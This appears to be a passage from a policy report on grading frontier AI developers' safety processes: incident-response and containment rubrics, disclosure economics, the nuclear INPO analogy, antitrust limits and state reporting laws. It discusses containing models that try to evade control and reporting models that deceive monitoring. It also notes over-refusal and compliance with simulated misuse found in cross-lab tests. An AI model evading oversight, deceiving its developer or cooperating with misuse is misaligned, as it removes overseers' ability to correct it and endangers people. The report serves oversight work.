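Meta's rank varies much more, so a reader who sees only one of these tables could easily misjudge the company. Among these five companies, Meta ranks last with GuideLight, fourth in the index, and third with SaferAI, a point ahead of Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute their own result to the texts of the frameworks. Meta's framework sets out concrete scenarios in which a model could cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind does better in ratings that also count published research and reports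 on individual models.

The agreement at the top of the rankings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratings share material. For its section on safety frameworks, the index uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence, although the index's own experts do the grading. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it ranked third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it would have been better if someone else had scored G42.

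Some indicators in the index don't measure how well a company runs its processes. One gives a company credit for answering the institute's survey. Another records whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and a developer could have excellent incident response but reject that call.

eWeek, in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, mentions a further assessment, which the University of California, Berkeley published in April 2026. It compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with a set of high-priority practices for managing risk, found that they met them to varying degrees, and called for better documentation and controls.

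### What the companies object to

The companies' main complaint is that the raters can't see most of what the companies do. According to Inc. Russia, Google said GuideLight's report did not reflect all of Google's safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished plan for containing a model that escapes control. Meta declined to say whether it had one. OpenAI said it had a procedure for restricting a model's permissions, suspending its work or taking it offline, and had already used the procedure.

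The complaint is partly fair. A company may have a process that it has not documented publicly, and it may have legal reasons to publish little. Lily Li, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, said that a company that breaks very specific public commitments could face claims of misleading advertising. A low public score may therefore partly reflect legal caution. But a company that says its practices are better than its documents suggest can show those practices to an outside assessor in confidence, and Google and Meta did not even say whether a plan existed.

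Mistral, which came last in the index, objected that the method did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its objection is reasonable for some controls, since it cannot monitor or switch off a copy on someone else's computer. But testing before release arguably matters more for an open model, because the company cannot take the model back. Mistral also did not answer the survey, where it could have explained which questions did not apply.

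### Averages and minimum rules

An overall grade can hide one weak practice. For example, a hypothetical company that scores 3 out of 5 on five practices and 0 on its containment plan would still average 2.5. News reports of GuideLight's findings seem to contradict each other about Anthropic because they cite different scores. La Nación reported the overall grades, where Anthropic shared the best. Inc. Russia reported the scores for one practice, having a plan to contain a model that tries to evade human control, and Anthropic's was among the worst.

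A company that scores 3 on five practices and 0 on a sixth averages 2.5, which makes the company look halfway to full maturity. Under a rule like CMMI's staged form, where every practice must reach a level before the company does, it scores 0.

The two rules also reward different improvements. If the company raised its monitoring score from 3 to 5 but still published no containment plan, its average would rise to 2.83 and its minimum would stay at 0. If it instead published a rudimentary plan worth 1, its average would rise only to 2.67, but its minimum would rise to 1. A rival that scored 2 on everything would have a lower average than this company but a higher minimum.

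The minimum score is a better guide than the average when one practice depends on another, as containment depends on monitoring. Suppose monitoring catches 90% of a model's attempts to escape control, and staff contain 10% of those caught. The company stops 9% of the attempts (0.9 × 0.1), although the average of the two figures is 50%. Containment depends less on independent checks and the publication of results, because a company can contain a model without telling anyone. An average does less harm for these practices, and it is also useful for tracking a whole industry over time, because it changes when any score changes.

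An average also assumes that all the steps on the scale are the same size. Going from no plan to a bad one may matter far more or far less than going from a good plan to an excellent one, and readers can't tell which from the numbers 0 to 5.

SaferAI's scores are another example. Anthropic's four group scores are 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average 34%. OpenAI's are 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%, which average 33%. But OpenAI's lowest group score is higher than Anthropic's, at 28% to 21%. Most readers will never notice that the ranking at the top of the table depends on whether companies are compared by their average or their lowest score.

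A sensible report would present the profile of scores first and combine scores by taking the lowest only for practices that depend on one another. If the report must include a single overall score, it should show the lowest individual score beside it.

### A rubric for incident response

Incident response is a good process to start with because it leaves dated records. It runs from the moment someone notices that a model has done something it should not have to the changes the company makes afterwards. Raters have looked at different parts of it, and a company may be clearer about how to escalate an incident than about how to contain one. In the scoring sheet for the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), Anthropic and xAI got 75% for having defined procedures for escalating incidents, OpenAI 50%, Meta 10% and Google DeepMind 0%. When GuideLight asked about containment plans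 a year later, OpenAI scored highest and Anthropic lowest.

The rubric below adapts the five CMM levels, and its Level 3 uses GuideLight's description of a containment plan. The rubric is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on a developer.

| Level | How staff respond | Evidence the assessor should see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Absent or improvised | Whoever notices the problem decides what to do | No written procedure, or one that staff don't know about; incidents turn up in chat messages but in no common log |
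| 2. Repeatable | Teams that run the main products take the same steps each time, while others improvise | A rota of people on call; an incident log; several past incidents with the same sequence of steps |
| 3. Defined | One procedure covers every model, including those that only staff use. It states which permissions to revoke, who may keep working with the model, and when to shut it down | A procedure that predates the incidents; a random sample of incidents in which staff followed it; people in different teams who describe it in the same way |
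| 4. Measured | Staff time each stage, from detection to containment, and act when a response is too slow | Figures that the assessor can recalculate from the raw logs; results of unannounced drills; records of what managers did after a missed limit |
| 5. Improving | Staff change the procedure after incidents and drills, then check whether the change worked | Dated changes that name the incident behind them; figures from before and after; few repeats of the same failure |

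A company has to meet all the lower levels to get a higher one. The assessor should also record "not examined" separately from Level 1.

OpenAI's score for containment shows why the middle levels need careful scoring. According to Assodigitale, GuideLight gave OpenAI 3 out of 5 because the company had repeatedly suspended work, including training, after incidents and had described what had to happen before work restarted. Outsiders could not identify a formal plan. On the rubric above, the public evidence would support Level 2. An assessor could raise that to Level 3 after finding a company-wide procedure inside OpenAI and records of staff following it.

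Each level needs a separate mark for confidence. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues define grade an assessment as a whole, but confidence can vary a lot between findings in the same assessment. Three marks are enough:

- low, if the assessor relied on documents and statements that the company selected;
- moderate, if the assessor drew a random sample of incidents and questioned staff separately;
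- high, if the assessor also checked the incident log against records from elsewhere and watched a real response or an unannounced drill.

Suppose a developer has a polished incident procedure and a dashboard showing that staff take a median of 35 minutes to contain a misbehaving model. The developer logged 40 incidents in the past year. The assessor draws 20 at random and finds that staff followed the procedure in 17. The other three involved research models that only employees use, and the researchers improvised because they thought the procedure applied only to products. Two of the researchers say so in separate interviews.

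A rater who had seen only the procedure and the dashboard might have given this company Level 4. The right grade is Level 2, because the procedure does not in practice cover every model, and measuring product teams' response times does not make up for that. Confidence is moderate because the assessor chose the cases but did not check that the log was complete. The report could say "Level 2, moderate confidence" and add that the company would reach Level 3 by extending the procedure to research models and showing that researchers use it. A board would find this more useful than either number alone.

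A company with very few incidents is harder to grade. Its models may rarely cause problems, or its staff may be failing to notice them. Two incidents a year are also too few to calculate a meaningful average response time. Drills help with both problems. With the agreement of one senior executive, an assessor can plant a false alarm and see whether anyone reacts, how long they take, and whether the episode appears in the log.

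### Weaknesses of maturity scores

The most common mistake is to grade documents and report the result as if it described conduct. xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, yet released Grok 4 without the usual report on them, as Stelling and colleagues point out. They acknowledge that their method overrates a company that writes detailed promises and breaks them, and underrates one that works carefully and publishes little. The Future of Life Institute has the same difficulty because it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. An assessor inside the company can do much better, but only by spending the time on past cases instead of written policies.

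Raters also disagree, and published scores rarely show by how much. The institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential. At SaferAI, one researcher first scored each criterion, two others reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but it also means nobody knows how much two people scoring independently would have differed.

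A change in a company's score can be hard to interpret. In the July 2025 sheet for the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI scored 57% for setting a risk tolerance, meaning a statement of how much risk the company will accept. In the later SaferAI study, which uses nearly the same criteria, no company reached 25% for defining one. In August, xAI had replaced its draft framework with a final version that omitted the draft's specific capability thresholds. The criterion had also changed, from requiring a tolerance for "most" risks to requiring one for "all" of them. Either change could have lowered xAI's score, and an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed.

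Two assessors can measure their disagreement with little effort by grading the same processes separately, before they discuss them, and comparing the results. The raw rate of agreement overstates their reliability when most processes fall into two levels. If each assessor gives Level 1 to half the processes and Level 2 to the other half, they would be expected to agree on 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With 70% agreement, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, which is too low to put much weight on a one-level difference between two companies.

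Companies will also optimise for the score once customers or regulators care about it. A defence contractor that needs Level 3 to bid has a strong reason to produce whatever paperwork the appraisers want, and the same could easily happen with safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that matched its peers' best commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They offer this as proof that higher scores are feasible, but it also means that a company with a median score could triple it by copying paragraphs, without its engineers doing anything differently. Grading conduct makes this harder, and so does drawing the cases at random and running unannounced drills. A company that improves its incident response just to do well on those drills will still be better prepared for a real incident.

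Grades can also discourage honesty. A developer that logs every minor incident gives an assessor more failures to find than one that logs only disasters. To counter this, the rubric grades how staff handled incidents, not how many there were, but a nervous manager may not trust it.

The last weakness, which better evidence will not remove, is that a mature process can serve a bad standard. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that scores well because it defines clear thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Its staff could test every model on time, measure how long the tests take and improve them each year, all of which would count towards Level 5. Similarly, reliably containing a rogue model within 35 minutes is good enough if the model needs a day to cause serious harm, but not if it needs ten minutes.

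As the scores for risk tolerance show, developers have hardly begun to state how much risk they would accept, so an assessor has little to compare the remaining risk with. An assessor can still report that a company runs its safety processes at Level 4, but should say in the same sentence that the grade does not mean the company's models are safe.

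## How competition affects what developers will share

An assessor can grade only what the developer agrees to show. A developer that trusts the assessor may still withhold information because of what its competitors, customers or opponents in court could do with the findings. Confidentiality removes only some of these worries.

### Four reasons to hold back

Developers may fear that sharing information about their safety processes will reveal trade secrets, make them look worse than a rival, create evidence for lawsuits, or slow a release. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes similar obstacles and adds that a developer may refuse to take part unless its competitors run the same risks.

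Confidentiality works best for trade secrets, because readers can use an assessor's conclusion without knowing how the company trains its models. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share training details only with governments, and tell rivals and outside experts only about risks, harms and safeguards. An incident report would describe what the model did but leave out its architecture, data and training methods. They admit that these two kinds of information are hard to separate, because some techniques are both safeguards and selling points. Assessors will also remember what they learned at one developer when they work with another, which a contract can't prevent.

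The fear of looking worse than a rival is harder to ease, because hiding which companies did badly also means hiding which did well. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing company names from reports shared with other developers, but note that readers may recognise a company from the tests it ran. Withholding names works only if the group of companies is large enough, and even then customers can't tell which companies to reward for being careful.

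Confidentiality gives companies little protection in lawsuits. A non-disclosure agreement binds the people who sign it, but a court can still order a company to hand over a report. If the report describes weak safeguards, a plaintiff could use it to argue that the company knew about them. Limiting the number of copies helps a little, but real protection has to come from the law. Kolt and colleagues propose that legislators shield companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. They also warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage companies from testing thoroughly.

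Even a confidential assessment can delay a release. Engineers answering an assessor's questions aren't preparing the next release, and a serious finding may force the company to postpone it. Scheduling the review between releases reduces the disruption to engineers' work, but a postponement is tolerable only if competitors face similar reviews. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could commit collectively and each pay a deposit, which they would get back gradually for participating in good faith. The deposit would have to be very large to matter to a company that expects to earn far more by releasing a model early.

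### The argument that silence gives a company away

Economists have argued that companies might disclose a great deal voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reasoned that a company with good news will publish it, so buyers should take silence as bad news.

Suppose developers' safety ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and each can prove its own level at no cost. Buyers value a developer at the level it proves or, if it proves nothing, at the average level of all the silent developers. If every developer stays silent, that average is 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by publishing. The rest then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 gain by publishing too. The average falls to 0.125, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer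 has nothing to gain.

The argument assumes that companies can't lie and that buyers know the companies have the information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined what happens when buyers are unsure whether a company has it. If some developers have never run a particular test, a developer with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. An assessor can make this harder by reporting whether the test took place, even if the results stay confidential.

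Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, replied that publishing can hurt a company because competitors read what it publishes. So a silent company might be a bad one, or a fairly good one with information to keep from competitors.

To see how much difference this makes, call the cost of disclosure *c* and the level at which a company is indifferent *t*. Companies below *t* stay silent, so buyers value them at their average, *t*/2. A company exactly at *t* is worth *t* − *c* to itself if it publishes and *t*/2 if it doesn't. Setting these equal gives

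*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

If publishing costs 0.2, only companies worth more than 0.4 publish, and buyers value the silent ones at 0.2. A company worth 0.5 publishes because it keeps 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A company worth 0.3 would keep only 0.1, so it stays silent. If publishing costs 0.5 or more, no company publishes, because even a perfect one would keep at most 0.5, and buyers already value a silent company at 0.5 when all of them are silent.

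A confidential assessment could increase what the public learns. If an assessor could vouch for a developer's safety level without revealing anything useful to rivals, the cost might fall from 0.2 to 0.05. Under the formula, the threshold would then fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and 90% of companies would disclose their level instead of 60%.

Disclosure will harm some companies more than others, which the simple model does not account for. If the main harm is the loss of trade secrets, the best developers may have the most to lose, and silence is then weaker evidence of a problem. Fear of lawsuits makes silence stronger evidence, because a company with poor safeguards has more to lose from a written record of them.

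### Whether audiences distrust silence enough

Unravelling also depends on how people interpret silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. Another player, the receiver, then guessed the number. The sender earned more when the guess was higher, and the receiver earned more when it was more accurate.

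Senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender showed no number. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, so hiding a low number was usually a good decision, not a misunderstanding of the game.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when players did not get repeated feedback. Experience also seemed to help in an earlier experiment, reported in *Theories and Tests of "Blind Bidding" in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, 1989). Sellers chose whether to reveal the quality of what they were selling, and behaviour moved towards full disclosure as the players gained experience.

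Outside the laboratory, companies can earn more by withholding information. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found that when distributors withheld a film from critics before release, this was associated with 10% to 30% higher box-office revenue in the United States and with disappointed audiences. Some filmgoers apparently didn't consider why there were no reviews.

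The model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If buyers ignore silence and value every silent company at 0.5, then with a disclosure cost of 0.2, only companies worth more than 0.7 publish. That is half as many as when buyers correctly treat silence as a bad sign.

The public will probably trust silent AI developers too much, because it seldom finds out what they were hiding and so gets little feedback that would make it more suspicious. Insurers and large customers could learn faster if they compared many assessments with what happened afterwards. Raters can help the rest of the public by giving silence a low score, but Google and Meta still did not say whether they had a containment plan after GuideLight gave them low grades.

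### How nuclear operators came to share

The owners of American nuclear power plants have shared very unflattering findings for more than forty years through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Its members have always included every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. INPO has an annual budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, including specialists on loan from the plants. It describes its methods in its own chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

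INPO or its international partner evaluates each plant about every two years. For the larger reviews, a team of around 18 to 25 experts watches people at work, including operators in a simulated emergency. In its evaluations, INPO gives the plant an overall grade from 1 to 5, and the team presents its results to the chief executive of the company that owns the plant.

INPO's reports are confidential, and members may not pass them to outsiders or use them for competitive advantage. Members also try to keep INPO documents out of lawsuits. INPO says people speak frankly to its teams because they expect the information to stay private. Members do share performance data and accounts of equipment failures and other events. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), managers can use these data to compare their plants with the rest of the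 industry.

The ratings have also put pressure on chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes a closed annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives one another's latest ratings, company by company. This practice may have changed, since INPO now considers the details of individual plants' evaluations inappropriate to share. Either way, a chief executive with a poor rating has to answer to an INPO board made up largely of other chief executives.

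If a member ignores serious problems, INPO takes them to the member's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and can finally suspend its membership. During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed specific problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. According to Wallace's presentation on the industry's self-regulation, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more power.

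INPO's ratings affect what its members pay for insurance, because members have instructed it to send its evaluation reports to their collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The commentator Jack Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, under which all reactor operators have to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. Each operator therefore has a direct financial interest in the safety of the others.

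The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO with the power to order a plant to close. If INPO learns that a member has broken federal rules and the member doesn't report it, INPO must make sure the Commission finds out. Rees's account of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows why the Commission matters. INPO had criticised the plant in private for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the company's board, and the top executives left.

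### How well INPO has worked

Jim Ellis, then INPO's president, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible annual output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010, World Nuclear News reported that year. He said automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven per reactor a year to an average of none, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six.

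It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO. Every American operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the figures come from INPO itself. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, also credits the operators' own safety culture, a strong regulator, and the regulator's decision to focus on the largest risks. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and concluded that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is better evidence than a simple comparison over time, but fewer shutdowns do not necessarily mean a lower chance of catastrophe.

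INPO has also missed serious problems. It had been evaluating the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years when workers there discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

Ho Nieh, the current chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Coming from a regulator, this is good evidence that confidentiality can get assessors deep access, but it does not show that INPO could do without the regulator. William Reilly, co-chair of the oil spill commission, described INPO's self-regulation as a complement to government oversight, "not a substitute". Nieh has nevertheless cited the industry's safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections, which could weaken the government oversight that helped make INPO effective.

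### What AI developers lack

The most important missing condition is that developers share the losses from accidents. No insurance scheme makes OpenAI pay for Anthropic's accidents, for example. An accident at one developer might well bring stricter rules for all of them, but that developer's customers might also move to its rivals.

AI developers also compete much more directly than American utilities did in 1979, when most utilities had local monopolies and all of them sold the same electricity. An engineer who learned a better way to maintain a pump while reviewing another utility's plant was not going to help their own employer take that utility's customers. INPO expected to borrow about 650 such people for short assignments in 2025. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks examining Anthropic's safety processes could easily learn something valuable about its next model, so AI developers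 need assessors who don't work for their rivals.

Safer practices are often more profitable for nuclear plants. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. By contrast, an AI developer that delays a release to fix a safety problem may lose revenue without gaining anything its customers notice.

No regulator licenses frontier developers the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, but without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If a member ignored its findings, the body could presumably do little more than complain or expel that member. A company that left could still sell its models.

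INPO is having trouble recruiting companies where these conditions are weaker. When Camacho wrote in April 2026, only one of nine companies in a government programme to build new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Many of these companies are start-ups that have never run a plant. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework without knowing how the regulator would oversee small reactors. AI developers resemble these start-ups more than they resemble the utilities that founded INPO.

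If insurers and corporate customers begin to ask for audits, as Brundage expects, they could close some of the gap through their contracts with developers. Boards could compare their company's grade with an anonymous range of grades for the industry. Neither step requires publication, but insurers and customers would have to be willing to turn away a developer that refused an audit.

### What frontier developers already share

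AI developers do share some information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement that covers three kinds, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes:

- vulnerabilities, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biology or cyberattacks.

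Sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' lawyers for about a year to decide what its information-sharing agreement would cover, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. When its director, Chris Meserole (2026), testified to Congress in June 2026, the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member.

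The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of methods for bypassing safeguards and improved safety protocols. It is encouraging that members use the agreement at all, but outsiders cannot tell how much they share, how quickly, or what they leave out.

The agreement fits the economists' account fairly well. Someone who finds a way around one company's safeguards may well try it on another's, so each member benefits from a warning. Admitting that a model is vulnerable to a new attack is also not very embarrassing when every other model probably is too. But a record showing that staff skipped a test or ignored an alarm mostly reflects badly on the company that shares it, and none of the three categories specifically covers such records.

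Developers also cooperate when they face a common competitor. In April 2026 the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by training new ones on their outputs. American officials estimated that unauthorised copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person familiar with the findings. The work also has a safety rationale, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but the companies would have a strong financial reason to cooperate anyway.

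Kolt and colleagues recommend a rule of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. This stops companies from benefiting without contributing. But a company that doesn't contribute gets no warnings, and its models may be the ones for which warnings matter most. It would make sense to exempt urgent warnings from the rule.

### The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other

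In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released. Each company relaxed some of the usual safeguards around its models so that the tests could run. The companies published their results on the same day in August. Anthropic described its tests in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025).

Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models in most tests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more questions but also got more wrong.

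The exercise eased the fear of looking worse than a rival by exposing both companies at once. Each published unflattering results about the other, and some about itself. The exercise also required disclosing few trade secrets, since the models were already on sale and neither company had to show the other its incident log, release decisions or an unreleased model. It is therefore a good precedent for testing models, but provides little evidence about whether rivals would open their safety processes to each other.

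In *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, Zeff (2025) reported that shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to its models, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the two events were unrelated. Even so, a company that depends on a rival for access can lose it over a commercial dispute, which is another reason to use an independent assessor.

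### What competition law permits

Companies sometimes cite competition law as a reason not to share information. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices, but they usually judge exchanges of information by their likely effects, considering what the companies exchanged, how recent the information was, and how concentrated the market is. An exchange between three leading AI developers therefore carries more legal risk than the same exchange between fifty small firms.

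Sharing technical information about security carries relatively little antitrust risk. In their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014), the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission wrote that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, and contrasted it with exchanging prices, output or business plans. Most of what the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers looks much more like threat information than like those commercial details.

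There is less guidance on other kinds of cooperation. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described arrangements they would normally leave alone. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, but had not issued one when AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* appeared later that year. The statute stayed the same, so the withdrawal did not make any exchange illegal, but it left companies less sure where the limits are.

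The commentary in AI Central also makes a good case for caution. A company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model reaches the market. Rivals might also agree on a standard that is too low. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million but did not fine Daimler, because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers could likewise agree, in the name of a common safety standard, to test no more than it requires.

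An agreement to slow down carries the most obvious antitrust risk. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that they illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A central question in the case is likely to be whether the companies' public statements amounted to an agreement.

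Developers disagree about whether they need a government waiver to coordinate on safety. Anthropic proposed a limited one, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies could work together on safety without it, as reported in Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* asked its contributors whether existing principles were enough for an agreement to slow or coordinate releases. The need for a waiver probably depends on what the companies want to do. They are unlikely to need one to warn each other about a vulnerability, but they have much more reason to want one before agreeing on when to release their models.

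The table applies these principles to information that might come up in an assessment. It is a starting point for a conversation with lawyers, and the risk in each case depends on the details.

| What rivals might exchange | Likely risk | A safer way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and attacks | Low | Share the technical details, without customer or sales information |
| Causes of past incidents | Low to moderate | Leave out unreleased products and commercial plans |
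| Safety test results for released models | Low to moderate | Publish them, or let an independent assessor compare them |
| Test results for unreleased models | High | Show them only to the assessor |
| Prices, release dates and plans for computing power | High | Do not exchange them |
| A promise to delay a release if others do | Very high | Take legal advice first, and ask the government for explicit authority |

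Developers that share information through an assessor can still face antitrust risk. If an assessor tells one developer when another plans to release a model, a court may treat the assessor as a channel between them. The assessor should collect information from each company separately and leave future products and prices out of what it passes to the others. Each developer should then decide on its own how to respond and keep a record of its reasons.

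## What the law requires to be reported, published or protected

An assessor and a developer can agree to keep a great deal confidential, but their agreement can't cancel either one's legal duties. Suppose an assessor promises to keep all its findings secret, then discovers that a model has been deceiving the developer's monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. From January 2027, the developer will have 72 hours to tell New York State, whatever the contract says. A court might later order the assessor to hand over its notes. If the developer fires the employee who alerted the assessor, the new AI laws may not protect that employee.

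### Which laws apply, and from when

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws covering developers that train frontier models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois modelled its law on the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will run the same models everywhere. The EU AI Act has a lower threshold and presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

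| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Effective dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice for those models | Voluntary | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, not yet in force | 1 January 2027 |
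| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, not yet in force | 1 January 2027; framework and annual audit from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 (accredited auditors) | Signed, rules in preparation | Application rules due by 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 (auditor register) | Signed, register in preparation | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

Summaries of these laws can be out of date. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says that New York defines a catastrophe as harm to 100 people. The amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, as California and Illinois do. New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

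The Trump administration opposes the state laws, and federal rules may also replace parts of them. New York and Illinois already let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule if the state approves it, but Illinois accepts only a rule that also requires independent audits. The voluntary White House Accord would probably not qualify.

### What developers must report and publish

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signatories must also give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework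 within five business days of adopting it, and a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time of release, with a short extension in some cases. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Meta refused to sign the Code, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Code usually requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, although a signatory that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator can go ahead without one. It asks signatories to give the AI Office any reports by outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A carelessly written confidentiality agreement could therefore keep an evaluator's report from the AI Office.

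The American laws require more to be made public. A large developer must publish its safety framework and follow it. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models its own staff use.

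Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and each state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, once a year.

This category is narrow. An incident counts if the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model kills or injures someone, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only if it met the conditions about deception. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity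 breaches seems to fit the attack better. An assessor should therefore ask for the company's own incident log rather than rely on what it has reported to a state.

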